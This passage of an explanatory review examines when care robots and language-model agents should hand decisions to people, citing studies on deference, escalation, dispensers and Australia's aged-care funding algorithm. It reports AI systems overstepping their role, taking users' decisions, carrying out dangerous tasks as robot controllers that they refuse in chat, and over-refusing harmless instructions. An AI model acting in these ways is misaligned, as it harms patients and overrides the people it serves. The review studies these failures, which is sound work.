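Researchers have since tried to reduce the number of questions and to cover more kinds of failure. *CoFineLLM* (2025) trains the language model to produce shorter lists, so the robot asks for help less often. *ENCP* (2026) applies conformal prediction to robots that navigate by following verbal instructions.

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, drop the assumption that the robot can carry out whatever it plans. Their software samples ten possible movements of a robot arm, predicts the result of each and describes it in words. A model that handles both images and text then compares the descriptions with the instruction. The robot acts if one description fits and asks what the person meant if several do. If only "none of the above" remains, the robot asks a person to take control and correct the movement, then learns from the correction.

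This system was calibrated on 80 examples with a target of 85%. When a real arm sorted cups into bins, it needed human help for about 6% of its steps, compared with 10% when a person watched and stepped in at will. A third method, which called for help when several copies of the robot's control software disagreed, needed it for 16% of steps.

Their list also has to include every option that could fit the instruction. If someone says to put a block in the hole on their "dominant-hand side", the robot should ask which hand is dominant rather than assume it is the right. A care robot should also ask about preferences, because the person in front of it may not share the most common one.

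### One plausible action and no authority to take it

These methods deal with doubt about what someone wants or what the robot can do. Suppose a woman refuses her blood pressure tablet because it makes her dizzy, but says she would take half. The robot's model gives 97% to offering her half a tablet and no more than 2% to any other option. Only that action stays on KnowNo's list, and 97% is above the cost rule's threshold of 95%. Under either method, the robot would offer her half a tablet, even though only the prescriber may change the dose.

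The opposite mistake, asking unnecessarily, is less serious. If the woman is happy to take her tablet and the model assigns a 50% probability each to water and juice, two actions remain and the robot asks, although it could have brought either.

A provider could fix the first error by marking which actions the robot may take and requiring a call whenever the list includes any other action. The prescriber would then decide about the half tablet. But the software would have to recognise "offer her half" as a change of dose, and a provider cannot label every possible action in advance. Providers may want to leave that recognition to the language model.

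### Do language models hand decisions back?

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on 500 invented requests to make an important life decision. In each request, the user says they will act on the answer and gives reasons why the model should decide. Another model, OpenAI's o3, marked the replies, with 100 for full deference to the user, and the average was 39.2. A typical reply expressed some hesitation but still recommended a course of action.

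A separate set of 500 requests tested whether the models asked for crucial information that the user had left out. Newer models from three developers were far better at asking, but no better at leaving the decision to the user.

| Model | Asks for missing information | Defers important decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1.1 | 74.2 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus (August 2025) | 62.2 | 57.8 |
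| GPT-4o (November 2024) | 0.4 | 38.4 |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 77.9 | 37.4 |
| Grok-3 (February 2025) | 33.5 | 21.4 |
| Grok-4 (July 2025) | 78.3 | 14.2 |

Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash showed the opposite pattern, with 8.7 for asking and 80.5 for deferring. So a robot that asks sensible questions about missing facts may still take decisions that belong to someone else, and a provider has to test asking and deferring separately.

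Sturgeon and colleagues later tested how far standing instructions change the behaviour of nine models from 2026. One instruction told the model to support the user's autonomy and not take control of important decisions. Another told it to follow requests directly and avoid unnecessary caveats, delays and follow-up questions. The deferral score averaged 30.1 points higher under the first instruction. The difference was 51.4 points for DeepSeek-V3.2 but only 3.2 for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

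Some of that difference arises simply because the robot is following the first instruction, which describes the behaviour that the test rewards. But a manufacturer could still plausibly write the second if customers complained that a robot was slow. A provider should therefore test the robot with its exact instructions, and test it again whenever they change.

### Stating limits as a situation gets worse

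A robot may also handle the first problem well but overstep after the third. *Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (Bai, Ding and Taylor, 2026) tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on twelve healthcare tasks, such as registering emergency patients, checking identities and monitoring people overnight in a sleep clinic. Each model did each task five times, for 120 runs in total. The tasks got harder in three stages, each adding a new technical fault, a problem with the patient and a problem with staffing or workflow. The models only wrote plans, which no robot carried out.

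| What the plan does | Light difficulty (of 120) | Heavy difficulty (of 120) |
|---|---|---|
| Involves a person in the task | 10 | 120 |
| Makes the core of the task depend on a person | 0 | 88 |
| States a limit on ability or authority, or defers to someone qualified | 8 | 44 |
| Makes a concrete request to an identifiable role or team | 5 | 62 |

The models nearly always detected that something was wrong, and under heavy difficulty every plan involved a person. But only 37% of those plans stated a limit or deferred to someone qualified, and 41% went beyond the agent's role. One agent whose job was to register patients told a bleeding man to keep firm pressure on his bandage. That was probably good advice, and Bai and colleagues did not judge whether such steps were appropriate. Even so, an agent that calls for help may not stay within its role while it waits.

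The models also wrote a separate assessment of each situation. Under heavy difficulty, they mentioned a limit on ability or authority or deferred to someone qualified in 68 of the 120 assessments, compared with 44 of the plans. A developer could use this by asking the model a direct question before each action, such as whether the robot has permission to do it. Bai and colleagues did not test whether the answers would be reliable.

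### Harm in ordinary words

A model may fail to escalate a task because it does not detect anything unusual in it. Azeem, Hundt and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-Driven Robots Risk Enacting Discrimination, Violence, and Unlawful Actions*, asked four chatbots available in December 2023 to rate tasks for a robot with arms as acceptable or unacceptable. HuggingChat, which ran Llama 2, rated ten harmful tasks as acceptable, ChatGPT with GPT-3.5 eight, Gemini three and Microsoft's CoPilot one. The only harmful task that all four rated as acceptable was moving people's mobility aids out of their reach without permission.

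The chatbots' responses depended on how the instruction was worded. All four rejected "sexual predation", but two accepted an instruction to photograph a shower room every 15 minutes. Similarly, a model that would refuse to confine a resident might agree to tidy her walking frame into a corner, which could have the same effect. Azeem and colleagues ran each test only once and no robot moved, so the counts are rough. The chatbots are also now several generations old.

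Newer models generally did better in a test of this kind reported in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (Nakao and Takemoto, 2026). The test gave 270 harmful instructions, such as to give a patient medicine labelled for someone else, to 72 models that controlled a simulated robot in a patient's room. Another language model judged that the responses broke medical ethics in 54.4% of cases on average. The median rate was 23.7% for proprietary models and 72.8% for models that anyone can download, and the Claude models averaged 13.5%. Extra training on medical text made no significant difference overall.

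Nakao and Takemoto also rewrote every instruction to make it harmless. On average, the models wrongly refused 11.9% of the harmless versions, but Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5%. Reminding the 17 least safe models to be responsible lowered their average violation rate only from 90.1% to 84.6%. The reminder made one small medical model refuse almost every harmless instruction. Refusing is also different from escalating, because a robot that refuses to fetch the wrong medicine may not tell the nurse that somebody asked for it.

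### What changes when the model moves the robot

Text-only tests may overstate how well a robot would recognise danger. In *Refuses in Chat, Complies with Arms*, Sun, Leet and colleagues (2026) tested seven recent models on the same five tasks, both in text and as controllers of a two-armed robot. One task was to stab a doll. The other four sounded ordinary but were dangerous, such as putting a can of compressed air on a burner or pouring bleach and ammonia into one cup.

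In text, the models refused 73% of requests for instructions. When they controlled a simulated robot, they refused 18% to 25%, depending on the type of control. Six of the models then controlled a real robot, in 864 trials. They refused in 18% of the trials where they directed the position of the grippers. Three of the six also directed the joints, and refused in 41% of those trials. GPT-5.6 Sol refused every request in text and none on the real robot.

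Failure to recognise objects explains only part of the drop. When Sun and colleagues told the models what the objects were, the simulated robot still never refused the burner task. On the real robot, 174 attempts at that task went ahead without the model mentioning pressure, explosion or fire, although the same models named these dangers in text. The models also rarely refused after the robot had started to move (12 of 214 refusals).

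None of the five tasks involved a patient, and each was tested with only one wording, so the percentages do not apply to care. But the study used models as recent as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, so it is hard to argue that only older models have the problem. A provider should test a robot's escalations on the robot itself, because a good score in conversation is weak evidence of what the robot will do when it is handling medication.

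### Three ways to decide when to escalate

A provider can decide which cases to escalate by using fixed categories, the model's own judgement, or a combination in which the model may add escalations but never remove one. None of the studies above tested these three designs against each other, so the comparison below is an inference from them.

Fixed categories work well for decisions that people can name in advance, such as changing a dose, but they can miss unforeseen cases. A provider can reduce this problem by listing what the robot may do and sending everything else to a person, which would catch the half tablet even if nobody had thought of it. The list would still miss an ordinary action in unusual circumstances. For example, a robot that may tidy the living room could move someone's walking frame while they are in the bath. Fixed categories also cause needless calls when a rule is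 too broad for someone's situation.

A model that relies on its own judgement can recognise that the frame's owner will need it in a few minutes. But it may miss a danger that it would have identified in text, and changing its instructions can alter how often it defers. It can also make many needless calls if it is as cautious as some of the models Nakao and Takemoto tested.

The combined design keeps every call that the categories require and adds the model's own. As an invented example, take 1,000 decisions, of which 100 should go to a person. Suppose the categories miss 20% of those 100 and send 2% of the other 900 needlessly, while the model misses 40% and sends 10% needlessly. If their errors are independent, the results are:

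| Design | Missed escalations | Needless escalations | Total calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed categories | 20 | 18 | 98 |
| Model's own judgement | 40 | 90 | 150 |
| Categories, with additions by the model | 8 | 106 | 198 |

Adding the model catches 12 more decisions but causes 88 more needless calls. That could be worthwhile if the 12 include a double dose, but not if they concern the choice of a television channel. The cost rule can help by setting how sure the model must be before it acts without a call in cases that no category covers. It should not be able to cancel a call that a category requires.

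The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the errors are unlikely to be independent. The people who write the rules see moving a walking frame as tidying, and all four chatbots also treated it as an acceptable task. The errors are also linked if the same model both recognises the categories and decides when to add a call of its own, because a model that mistakes a refusal for a request to wait is unlikely to add one.

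For medicines, the category should therefore depend on something simpler than the model's interpretation. The robot could hand over a tablet only after a clear yes, bring it to the woman's mouth or hand and never to a worktop, and refer any other answer to a nurse. Her remark about the kettle would then lead to a call, whether or not one was needed. If she says the same thing every evening, she and the nurse can agree on a rule for it.

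## Who is asked, and what the robot does while it waits

Once a robot identifies a decision it should leave to a person, it needs rules for whom to ask, in what order, and what it may do until somebody answers. If someone refuses a dose of medication, the robot should ask that person first.

### The order of people

The list below starts with the person receiving care and brings in others only when there is a reason to. It follows from the criteria for escalation and from English law, and nobody has tested it on a robot.

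| | Who | When their turn comes | What they can settle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The person receiving care | Always | Whether to take the dose, and who should hear about it |
| 2 | A supporter they chose, such as a sister | The person wants help with the decision | Nothing alone; they help the person reach and express a decision |
| 3 | A legally appointed decision-maker | The person lacks the capacity to make this decision | The decision, within the powers of the appointment |
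| 4 | A nurse or care worker | Someone must find out why the person refused, or check on them | Practical help, and whether to involve the prescriber |
| 5 | The prescriber | The medicine, dose or timing may need to change | The prescription, but not whether the person takes it |
| 6 | Emergency services | Life may be in danger | Urgent treatment, which a person with capacity can still refuse |

The robot will not always call people in this order. It cannot assess the woman's mental capacity, so it should not call a legally appointed decision-maker just because she seems confused. It should call the nurse, who can talk to her and involve the appointed person if necessary. If she has collapsed, the robot should call emergency services first.

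Relatives appear on the list only if the person chose them or the law appointed them. In England and Wales, a daughter cannot decide for her mother just because she is next of kin, although carers acting in the mother's best interests would normally consult the daughter.

Some medicine dispensers are built to alert relatives. In *Improved Medication Adherence of an Elderly Diabetic Patient at a Dwelling Home*, Suzuki, Takahashi and Tofukuji (2024) tested a Japanese dispenser that alerts a designated contact, such as the patient's child, after a missed dose. A Canadian study protocol, *Usability of an automated medication dispensation device and adherence dashboard*, describes one that texts or emails designated caregivers. If the patient named the contact herself, the alert goes to a supporter she chose, but if her son filled in the form, he may learn something she wanted to keep private.

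### Supported decision-making and Article 12

Supported decision-making means helping a person to understand, reach and express their own decision instead of deciding for them. Its main basis in international law is Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006. Article 12 recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and requires states to provide the support they may need to exercise it. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that others must respect, and is different from mental capacity.

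In its first General Comment, in 2014, the committee that monitors the convention concluded that under Article 12 a lack of mental capacity never justifies taking away someone's legal capacity, and that states should replace systems in which others decide in a person's best interests. If nobody can find out what the person wants, even after significant efforts, others should follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences. Many states, including the United Kingdom, still allow best-interests decisions. But the committee and English law agree that the person should first get support to make the decision, and a robot can provide some of that support.

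When a woman refuses a dose, the robot might support her in deciding by explaining what the tablet is for, showing the explanation in large print, waiting until she is less tired, or ringing her sister. Persuasion can look much the same, so one check is whether the robot would give the same information, including the side effects, to someone who was about to say yes.

A rule that sends a disabled woman's refusal of a tablet to a nurse, so that the robot does not judge it, can itself take the decision away from her. Most people who skip a tablet tell nobody. In *User Perception of Automated Dose Dispensed Medicine in Home Care*, Mertz, Tornbjerg and Nøhr (2021) cite estimates that about half of people with chronic diseases do not take their medicine as recommended. When a woman who relies on a robot does the same, a professional may hear about it within minutes. If that professional also has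 a say in how much help she gets, a friendly phone call can feel like an order.

Supporters of escalation can reply that the robot can tell a nurse about the refusal and still leave the decision to the woman. Calling the nurse can help her get things she could not arrange alone, such as a smaller tablet or the prescriber's agreement to stop the medicine. If the robot told nobody, staff would also miss refusals based on a mistake, such as when she wrongly believes she has already taken the pill.

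The reply is convincing only if her refusal stands during and after the call, and the message asks the nurse to help her rather than make sure she takes the dose. She also has to know in advance which refusals the robot reports, and be able to name her sister as the first contact. Without these conditions, the objection succeeds. It also succeeds when she refuses a single vitamin tablet, because a call would take away some of her privacy and help her very little.

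### When a machine speaks for someone

A machine could also act as the supporter, or speak for someone who can no longer decide. *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Foong and colleagues, 2026) tested this with decisions about whether to attempt resuscitation. Fifteen people in Singapore, aged 41 to 68, told a prototype agent what mattered to them, such as independence or not being a burden. They also rated how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then read five scenarios, ranging from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life. In each, the participant chose first, then a language model recommended a choice on their behalf and gave its reasons.

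Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7%. But in nine of those 65 cases, the agent had recommended the opposite of what the person had just chosen, and the person then changed their mind. The agent matched people's first choice in only 56 cases, or 75%. The lower figure matters more for a proxy, because an unconscious person cannot reconsider after hearing a recommendation. The nine changes of mind may reflect better thinking or simply persuasion, and the experiment could not distinguish between them.

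Human proxies also make mistakes. Sim and colleagues cite research in which proxies misrepresented patients' wishes in about a third of cases. One participant recalled panicking and telling the doctor the opposite of what his dying mother had wanted. But the agent had an easier task than most relatives, because the participants had just told it their preferences and corrected it after each scenario.

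Participants disagreed about how much authority the agent should have. One would have trusted it over a doctor, while others wanted a person to witness or approve its decisions. Sim and colleagues think its most feasible role over the next five to ten years is as an advocate that repeats and explains someone's wishes to other people.

A care robot could advocate for the woman in a limited way by playing her recorded explanation to the nurse. Each recording would need a date, because nine of the 15 participants changed at least one preference within a single session. An old recording should not outweigh what she says now.

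### What the robot may do while it waits

While the robot waits for an answer about a refused dose, it should keep the tablet safe. It may answer the woman's questions, bring her water and offer the dose again within the agreed limit. If she changes her mind while the dose is still safe to take, she can have it. Fall detection and meal reminders carry on as usual. The robot may not give the dose against her refusal, hide it, throw it away, follow her from room to room or delay her dinner until she agrees.

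The hold has to end before the next dose of the same medicine is due, because taking a tablet late and the next one on time could amount to a double dose. Waiting can also do harm much sooner. NICE's quality standard is that people with Parkinson's disease in hospitals and care homes take levodopa, which controls their movement, within 30 minutes of the prescribed time.

A provider can work out when the robot must start calling:

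latest time to start = last useful time for the dose − time allowed for unanswered calls − time the helper needs

Suppose a dose is due at eight in the evening and is useful until ten. The robot has three contacts and gives each ten minutes to answer, and the one who answers may need 45 minutes to reach the woman. The robot must therefore start calling by 8:45. If the dose is levodopa with a 30-minute limit, the robot would have to start by 7:15, which is 45 minutes before the dose is due. Calling faster would not solve this, because the journey alone can take longer than 30 minutes. She needs someone closer or a plan agreed beforehand with her prescriber.

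If a contact does not answer, the robot should try the next one. It must never treat the nurse's silence as permission to give the dose, although under Townsend and colleagues' rule for less urgent critical medicines, the robot gave the dose after waiting two hours. If none of the contacts answers, the robot can try an out-of-hours medical service, or an ambulance if life may be in danger. It should also tell the woman that it has not reached anyone, so that she can phone somebody herself.

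### Refusal and silence

The robot should press less after someone refuses a dose, because they have answered the question, and try harder after silence, because the person may be asleep, out of the room, hard of hearing or unconscious.

| | After a clear refusal | After silence |
|---|---|---|
| A dose is due | Stop at the agreed number of offers, and call a clinician if the medicine is critical | Repeat the prompt in another form, then ask someone to check on the person |
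| There may be an emergency | Ask a nurse or carer immediately whether to call for help anyway | Call for help at a set deadline |

A robot that mistakes a refusal for silence will keep asking someone who has already said no. If it mistakes silence for a refusal, it can leave an unconscious person on the floor, as the first version of the ALMI robot's fall rule would have done.

Pepper, a humanoid robot that helps people find their medicine, could easily mistake a refusal for a lack of response. It waits for confirmation at each step and repeats or rephrases the instruction if none comes, which suits someone who has forgotten or misunderstood. But it records speech only after the user presses a button on its tablet, so if a woman says no without pressing it, Pepper will miss her refusal and give the instruction again.

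Gangaraju and colleagues report that the recording buttons confused people even in their test with healthy adults, and they plan to replace them. In that test, they did not check whether Pepper moves from one level of help to the next at the right moment, or whether it stops when someone has had enough.

### A bedside robot that asks first

In *Ask Before It Tells*, Yoon (2026) presents Nuni, a prototype bedside robot built around a camera that can turn and tilt. When its software detects a possible sign of distress, such as staggering or a hand clutching the chest, Nuni asks the person before it alerts anyone:

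1. It shows a written prompt for 2.5 seconds.
2. It waits eight seconds for a response, such as a wave.
3. If none comes, it shows a second prompt for 2.5 seconds and waits another eight.
4. If there is still no response, it sends one alert, about 21 seconds after it detected the sign.

Yoon tested this sequence separately from the camera by feeding artificial events into the software. It behaved as intended in all 13 trials. When nobody responded, the alert came after 21.65 seconds on average.

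Detection was less reliable. Yoon recorded 28 short clips of one actor. The better detection software would have triggered a question in 12 of the 16 clips that showed distress, and a needless one in two of the eight clips of normal behaviour. It missed three of the four clips in which the actor clutched their chest. Another program had scored 97.7% on a standard set of videos but would have triggered a question in only two of the 16 distress clips.

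The way Nuni handles responses also needs work. It ignores a response while the prompt is still on the screen, so someone who waves immediately has to wave again. Any valid response cancels the alert, even if the person is waving for help. In one clip showing a headache, the software detected only hand gestures, so a person who holds their head in pain might cancel the alert too. Someone who has collapsed may be unable to read a written prompt. Yoon has not yet tested the robot with users.

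### A countdown that can only get shorter

*From Companion to Guardian* (Meng, Sandoval and colleagues, 2026) describes an emergency system built around a four-legged robot. A separate camera and microphone monitor the person for four signs: a sudden drop of the body, lying down for five seconds, eyes closed for five seconds, and phrases such as "I feel dizzy". If the software detects any of these, the robot asks "Are you okay?", a countdown starts, and the next step depends on the person's answer.

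| Response | Effect |
|---|---|
| "Okay" | Ends the check |
| "Help" | Starts the emergency response immediately |
| "Stop" | Halts the robot's movement, but not the countdown or the alerts |
| Silence | Starts the emergency response when the countdown ends |

The length of the countdown depends on a risk score:

R = min(1, 0.55F + 0.35L + 0.25E + 0.50V)

*F* stands for a fall, *L* for lying down, *E* for closed eyes and *V* for distressed speech. Each is 1 if the sign is present and 0 if not. The robot waits 60 seconds if the score is below 0.70, 40 seconds from 0.70, and 20 seconds from 0.90. When a new sign appears, the software recalculates the deadline:

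new deadline = the earlier of the current deadline and (now + the wait for the current score)

A fall alone scores 0.55, so the robot waits a minute before starting the alarm. If the person is still lying there about seven seconds after the software detected the fall, the score rises to 0.90 and the robot waits only 20 seconds more. The alarm then starts about 27 seconds after the fall was detected. The shorter wait is sensible because people who lie on the floor for a long time after a fall face a higher risk of complications and death.

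The system followed its rules in 105 automated trials and in 25 physical trials that one researcher acted out. Meng and colleagues did not measure whether the alerts reached anyone. They acknowledge that a sleeping person may not hear the question and could set off an alarm after a minute. The deadline still applies if the signs disappear, so someone who falls, gets up and walks away without answering would also set off the alarm.

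None of the four responses lets a person decline help. A man who has hurt his hip but does not want a call can only say "okay", which the system treats as confirmation that he is safe. A separate phrase, such as "don't call", would let the robot pass his refusal to a nurse. Some people will still say "okay" when they need help. Meng and colleagues cite research on alarm pendants in which many older people did not press the button in a real emergency because they did not want to burden others.

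### What dispensers do after a missed dose

Medicine dispensers have been used much more than these prototypes. *An In-home Advanced Robotic System to Manage Elderly Home-care Patients' Medications*, by Rantanen, Parkkari and colleagues (2017), describes a Finnish pilot of the Evondos dispenser. The machine holds single-dose sachets and reminds the patient with speech, sound, light and text. The patient presses a button to release the sachet. If the patient does not remove it within a set time, the machine locks it away and alerts the home-care unit, so a nurse can phone or visit. For problems with a sachet, the system has a chain of emergency contacts, and the alarm stays on until someone resolves the cause.

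*Home care professionals' experiences of successful implementation, use and competence needs* (Turjamaa, Vaismoradi and colleagues, 2022) is based on interviews with 62 Finnish home-care staff who used a robot with a similar routine. The robot also alerted them if someone tried to unlock it at the wrong time.

Locking the dose away prevents an overdose, but it makes a refusal harder to reverse. A woman who refuses her tablet at eight and changes her mind at eleven needs someone else to give it to her.

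Rantanen and colleagues tested the dispenser in a nursing home and then in people's own homes, for about 27 days per person on average.

| | Nursing home (17 people) | Own homes (27 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders | 1,371 | 2,090 |
| Machine failed to deliver the sachet | 27 | 15 |
| Patient did not remove the sachet | 5 | 12 |
| Sachets removed on time | 97.7% | 98.7% |

The paper's summary rounds the second percentage to 99%. This probably explains the range of 97.7% to 99.0% in Digi-HTA's *Evondos Medication Dispensing Service* (2019), a Finnish assessment of the product.

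Patients did not remove 59 sachets on time, 42 of them because the machine failed. After each failure, an investigator on duty made sure the patient got the medicine within one to two hours. An ordinary home-care service may have nobody free to do that. Digi-HTA therefore advises providers to draw up an action plan for alerts, covering how staff will check alarms and arrange extra visits. It also found little research on the product's benefits, and warns that the service may not suit people with delusions or in the later stages of dementia. A later assessment, FinCCHTA's *Evondos® medicine-dispensing service* (2023), likewise advises selecting users carefully.

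With suitable users, the number of alerts can be small. Island.is' *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* (2026) reports that a public health service in North Iceland has 75 Evondos dispensers, which together release an average of 186 sachets a day. The service reports adherence above 99.5%. If that is the share of sachets patients take on time, staff have on average fewer than one missed sachet a day to follow up.

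A sachet can also arrive on time with the wrong contents. *Lessons learned from the safety investigation of an omitted dose-dispensed medicine* (Tiirinki and Vuorio, 2026) describes a Finnish case in which a prescribed medicine was missing from a patient's machine-packed doses. Somebody had paused the patient's medicines in a computer system that did not clearly show which ones were paused, and the order then went to the packing unit without that medicine. A robot at home would have released those sachets as normal. If a patient refuses a sachet because a tablet seems to be missing, the nurse needs to hear that reason.

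### Why people left doses untaken

The dispenser studies reveal very little about refusal. *A Systematic Review on Pill and Medication Dispensers from a Human-Centered Perspective* notes that people may forget a dose, misunderstand the instructions or choose not to take it. An untouched sachet looks the same in each case. Rantanen and colleagues do not break down the reasons patients left 17 sachets in the machine. A nurse had also judged every participant in the home phase to be committed to taking their medicine. The results exclude two people who dropped out, one for lack of trust and one for fear of technology.

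In *Medication Dispensing Patterns Among Individuals With Serious Mental Illness*, Unick, Mattocks and colleagues (2026) followed 99 people in Maryland, half of them for more than two years. Their dispensers released 92.9% of scheduled doses. The researchers excluded every run of 14 or more missed doses, assuming the person was in hospital, on holiday or on a different medicine. If someone refused everything for over a week, those missed doses would therefore not be counted.

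The dispenser also prompts the user every 15 minutes for up to two hours, until they press a button and enter a code. Someone who only wants to stop the prompts can release the tablets and leave them on a shelf, and the record will still show the dose as dispensed. Unick and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot confirm whether anyone swallowed the medicine, though they cite evidence that dispensing and taking it are closely correlated. A grant to the dispenser's developer supported the research.

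Black participants had a 29% lower rate of dispensing than White participants in the study's statistical model. Without data on the reasons, nobody can tell whether they refused more often, found the schedule less convenient or got their medicine another way. A provider would need to know which before it could help.

Dispensers could collect some of this information with a second button for "I don't want this one", followed by an optional question about why. Pressing the button would stop the prompts, and the care team would no longer have to guess whether someone had forgotten.

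### What to tell the nurse

A good handover message gives the nurse enough to help without making the judgment for her. When nobody responds to Nuni, its alert contains a label for unresolved distress, the sign that started the check and the time. That may be enough to send someone to the bedside, but a refused dose needs more. In this invented example, the medicine is apixaban, which prevents blood clots:

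> **Please speak to Ruth Evans, 81, by 8:45 pm.** She is at home alone and refused her 8 pm apixaban (5 mg), saying, "Not tonight. My nose bled for an hour this morning." The robot offered the tablet at 8:00 and 8:15, and she said no both times. That tablet is now locked away. The dispenser released this morning's tablet at 8:10 am, but it is not known whether she swallowed it or whether she is still bleeding. She knows about this message, would like a phone call and does not want her son told. Her prescriber's time limit for the evening dose is 11 pm. If you do not reply by 8:30 pm, the robot will call the out-of-hours nurse.

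The most important part of the message is her reason for refusing, in her own words. Apixaban makes bleeding more likely, so her reason may call for medical advice tonight, whether or not she takes the tablet. A message that said only "refused medication" would leave that reason out.

Health workers often organise a handover under four headings: situation, background, assessment and recommendation. The robot can fill in the first two from its records. It should leave the assessment to the nurse and recommend only that the nurse talk to Mrs Evans by a certain time. If it asked the nurse to "ensure the dose is taken", it would be deciding the question it was supposed to pass on.

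Mrs Evans should hear the message before the robot sends it, unless that would delay urgent help. If the speech software has turned "my nose bled" into "my nose is red", she is the only person who can correct it.

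## Whether the person asked can and does decide

The message about Mrs Evans's apixaban helps her only if the nurse who reads it can act on it and pays attention to it. If the robot's console lets the nurse confirm a decision but not change it, or if this is her fortieth message of the evening, the robot has involved a person but gained little from her judgement. A provider can test for both power and attention before it relies on anyone.

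The best evidence on whether the person asked can and does decide comes from software and locked cabinets rather than robots. An Australian program sets home-care funding, an American one recommends prescription renewals, and hospital nurses take medicines from cabinets that control what they can remove. The person's role is the same with robots, since a nurse who answers a robot also has to accept or reject a machine's answer. However, the time available differs, because a funding decision can wait for days and a refused dose often cannot.

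### How Australia removed an override

Since November 2025, an algorithm has determined how much ongoing government-funded home care an older Australian receives. An assessor, who usually visits the person at home, records the person's health, abilities and circumstances in the Integrated Assessment Tool. The algorithm turns this information into a funding classification, and a separate algorithm sets the person's priority for the Support at Home programme. A second official, the assessment delegate, signs off the result.

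The classification algorithm starts with what the person can do, then accounts for how well their current help meets their needs. Finally, it adjusts for "compounding factors" that make their situation more complex than that of others with similar needs.

The health department tried out the assessment questions in 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The Australian Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Dot points on override* (2026), a set of internal papers the department released under freedom of information law, includes part of that review. Taylor Fry mainly considered a system that would run alongside funding assessments for a year without determining anyone's funding. It did not examine whether the algorithm would perform well enough to replace a human decision-maker.

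Early guidance promised assessors an override, but the department removed it before the launch, according to Liao's *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway*. HelloCare (2026), an aged-care news site, objects that the department did this without public consultation or an announcement. The department did tell the organisations that employ assessors. Its internal papers include talking points for phone calls on the eve of the launch, which was too late for anyone to contest the change before it took effect.

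The override function stayed in the software, and assessors could still use it to recommend short-term programmes, such as end-of-life care, or a move to residential care. But they were not allowed to use it to raise someone from level 3 to level 4 of ongoing home support, and the department planned to monitor whether they did. An inspector who saw the function on screen could easily have concluded that assessors had the final say.

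| Person | What they can do about an ongoing home-care classification |
|---|---|
| Assessor | Choose the answers that go into the tool, but not the level that comes out |
| Assessment delegate | Sign off the level, or request a correction within 42 days if there is an error |
| Older person or registered supporter | Ask the department for a review within 28 days of receiving the decision |

A care robot's console could divide power in the same way. Suppose a robot locks away a tablet because its log shows a dose at noon. If a nurse knows the entry is wrong, she can correct it, and the robot will release the tablet. But if the entry is right and the prescriber has just approved an extra dose by phone, she needs to override the lock, and a console that accepts only corrections gives her no honest way to do that. She might delete the noon entry to open the lock, leaving a false record for the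 next nurse. Assessors who think a classification is too low could similarly be tempted to exaggerate someone's needs.

### The government's case for consistency

Sam Rae, the minister for aged care, argues that people with the same needs should get the same funding wherever they live and whoever assesses them. In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Melbourne Drive* (2026), a transcript on the health department's website, he says that a human always makes the clinical assessment and that only the application of the rules is automatic. The department also points out that money for aged care is limited, so an assessor who is generous to one person may leave less for others.

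Research on prediction gives this argument some support. In 2000, the psychologist William Grove and colleagues combined 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those of a formula or statistical rule. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts were clearly better in only a small minority of studies. One reason is that a formula gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas a tired assessor may not.

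But the formulas in those studies predicted outcomes that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient recovered. Nobody can check in the same way whether someone *should* receive level 3 or level 4, because that also depends on how much independence the public is willing to pay for. Open Forum's *Australia's aged care algorithm comes under fire* makes the related criticism that no studies show how well the assessments predict the services people use or what happens to them. It also warns that errors in the tool's 11 clinical tests compound when the algorithm combines them. This can happen if the errors skew the result in the same direction, for instance because a proud man hides his difficulties in every test, but unrelated errors can partly cancel out.

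Paul Meehl, another psychologist and an early advocate of formulas, described the main exception in the 1950s. Suppose a formula predicts that a professor will go to the cinema on Friday, but he has just broken his leg. An observer should overrule the formula because it doesn't account for broken legs. Australia had such a case when the IAT's results repeatedly failed to reflect how urgently people with motor neurone disease needed help. Liao reports that the government announced a priority pathway for them on 3 June 2026.

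Meehl also thought experts too often believe they have found an exception that justifies overriding a formula (a "broken leg"). Assessors should therefore record why they override the algorithm, and someone should compare their cases. If one assessor raises 2% of classifications and a colleague with similar clients raises 30%, a manager can find out why. This would preserve much of the consistency the government wants, and designers could also learn from the reasons what the algorithm leaves out.

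The same issue arises for groups. According to the department's internal papers, assessors may not override the outcome for First Nations people and should instead consider using culturally appropriate tests within the IAT. That helps if the problem is an unsuitable memory test, but not if the algorithm gives the wrong weight to the answers. Parliament has since created a permanent Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander Aged Care Commissioner, who will start in July 2027. Xinhua's *Australian gov't to establish first dedicated commissioner for Indigenous aged care* (2026) reports that the commissioner will pass elders' feedback and priorities to regulators and inform government decisions. This could lead to better rules, but it is not a power to change one person's classification.

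### Reviews, the Ombudsman and the route planned for 2027

By June 2026, people had made 989 requests for review since the November launch, compared with 170 in the whole of the previous financial year. The department had finalised 606 of them. Liao gives the outcomes of 541:

| Outcome | Requests |
|---|---|
| Decision affirmed | 92 |
| Decision varied or set aside | 132 |
| Request withdrawn | 215 |
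| No legal standing | 102 |

Of the 224 decisions that the reviewers either upheld or changed, they changed 132 (59%). This rate can't be applied to all classifications, because people with strong cases are more likely to ask for a review and persist with it. Some decisions may also have changed because the assessor had entered something incorrectly.

In *Radio interview with Minister Rae, ABC Radio National* (2026), Rae says that only half a percent of 260,000 assessments between September and March led to a request for review. That period includes two months before the launch. A low rate of requests is also weak evidence that decisions are right, because an older person has 28 days to realise that the level is too low and write to the department, perhaps while ill. The assessor is better placed to notice the mistake but cannot correct it.

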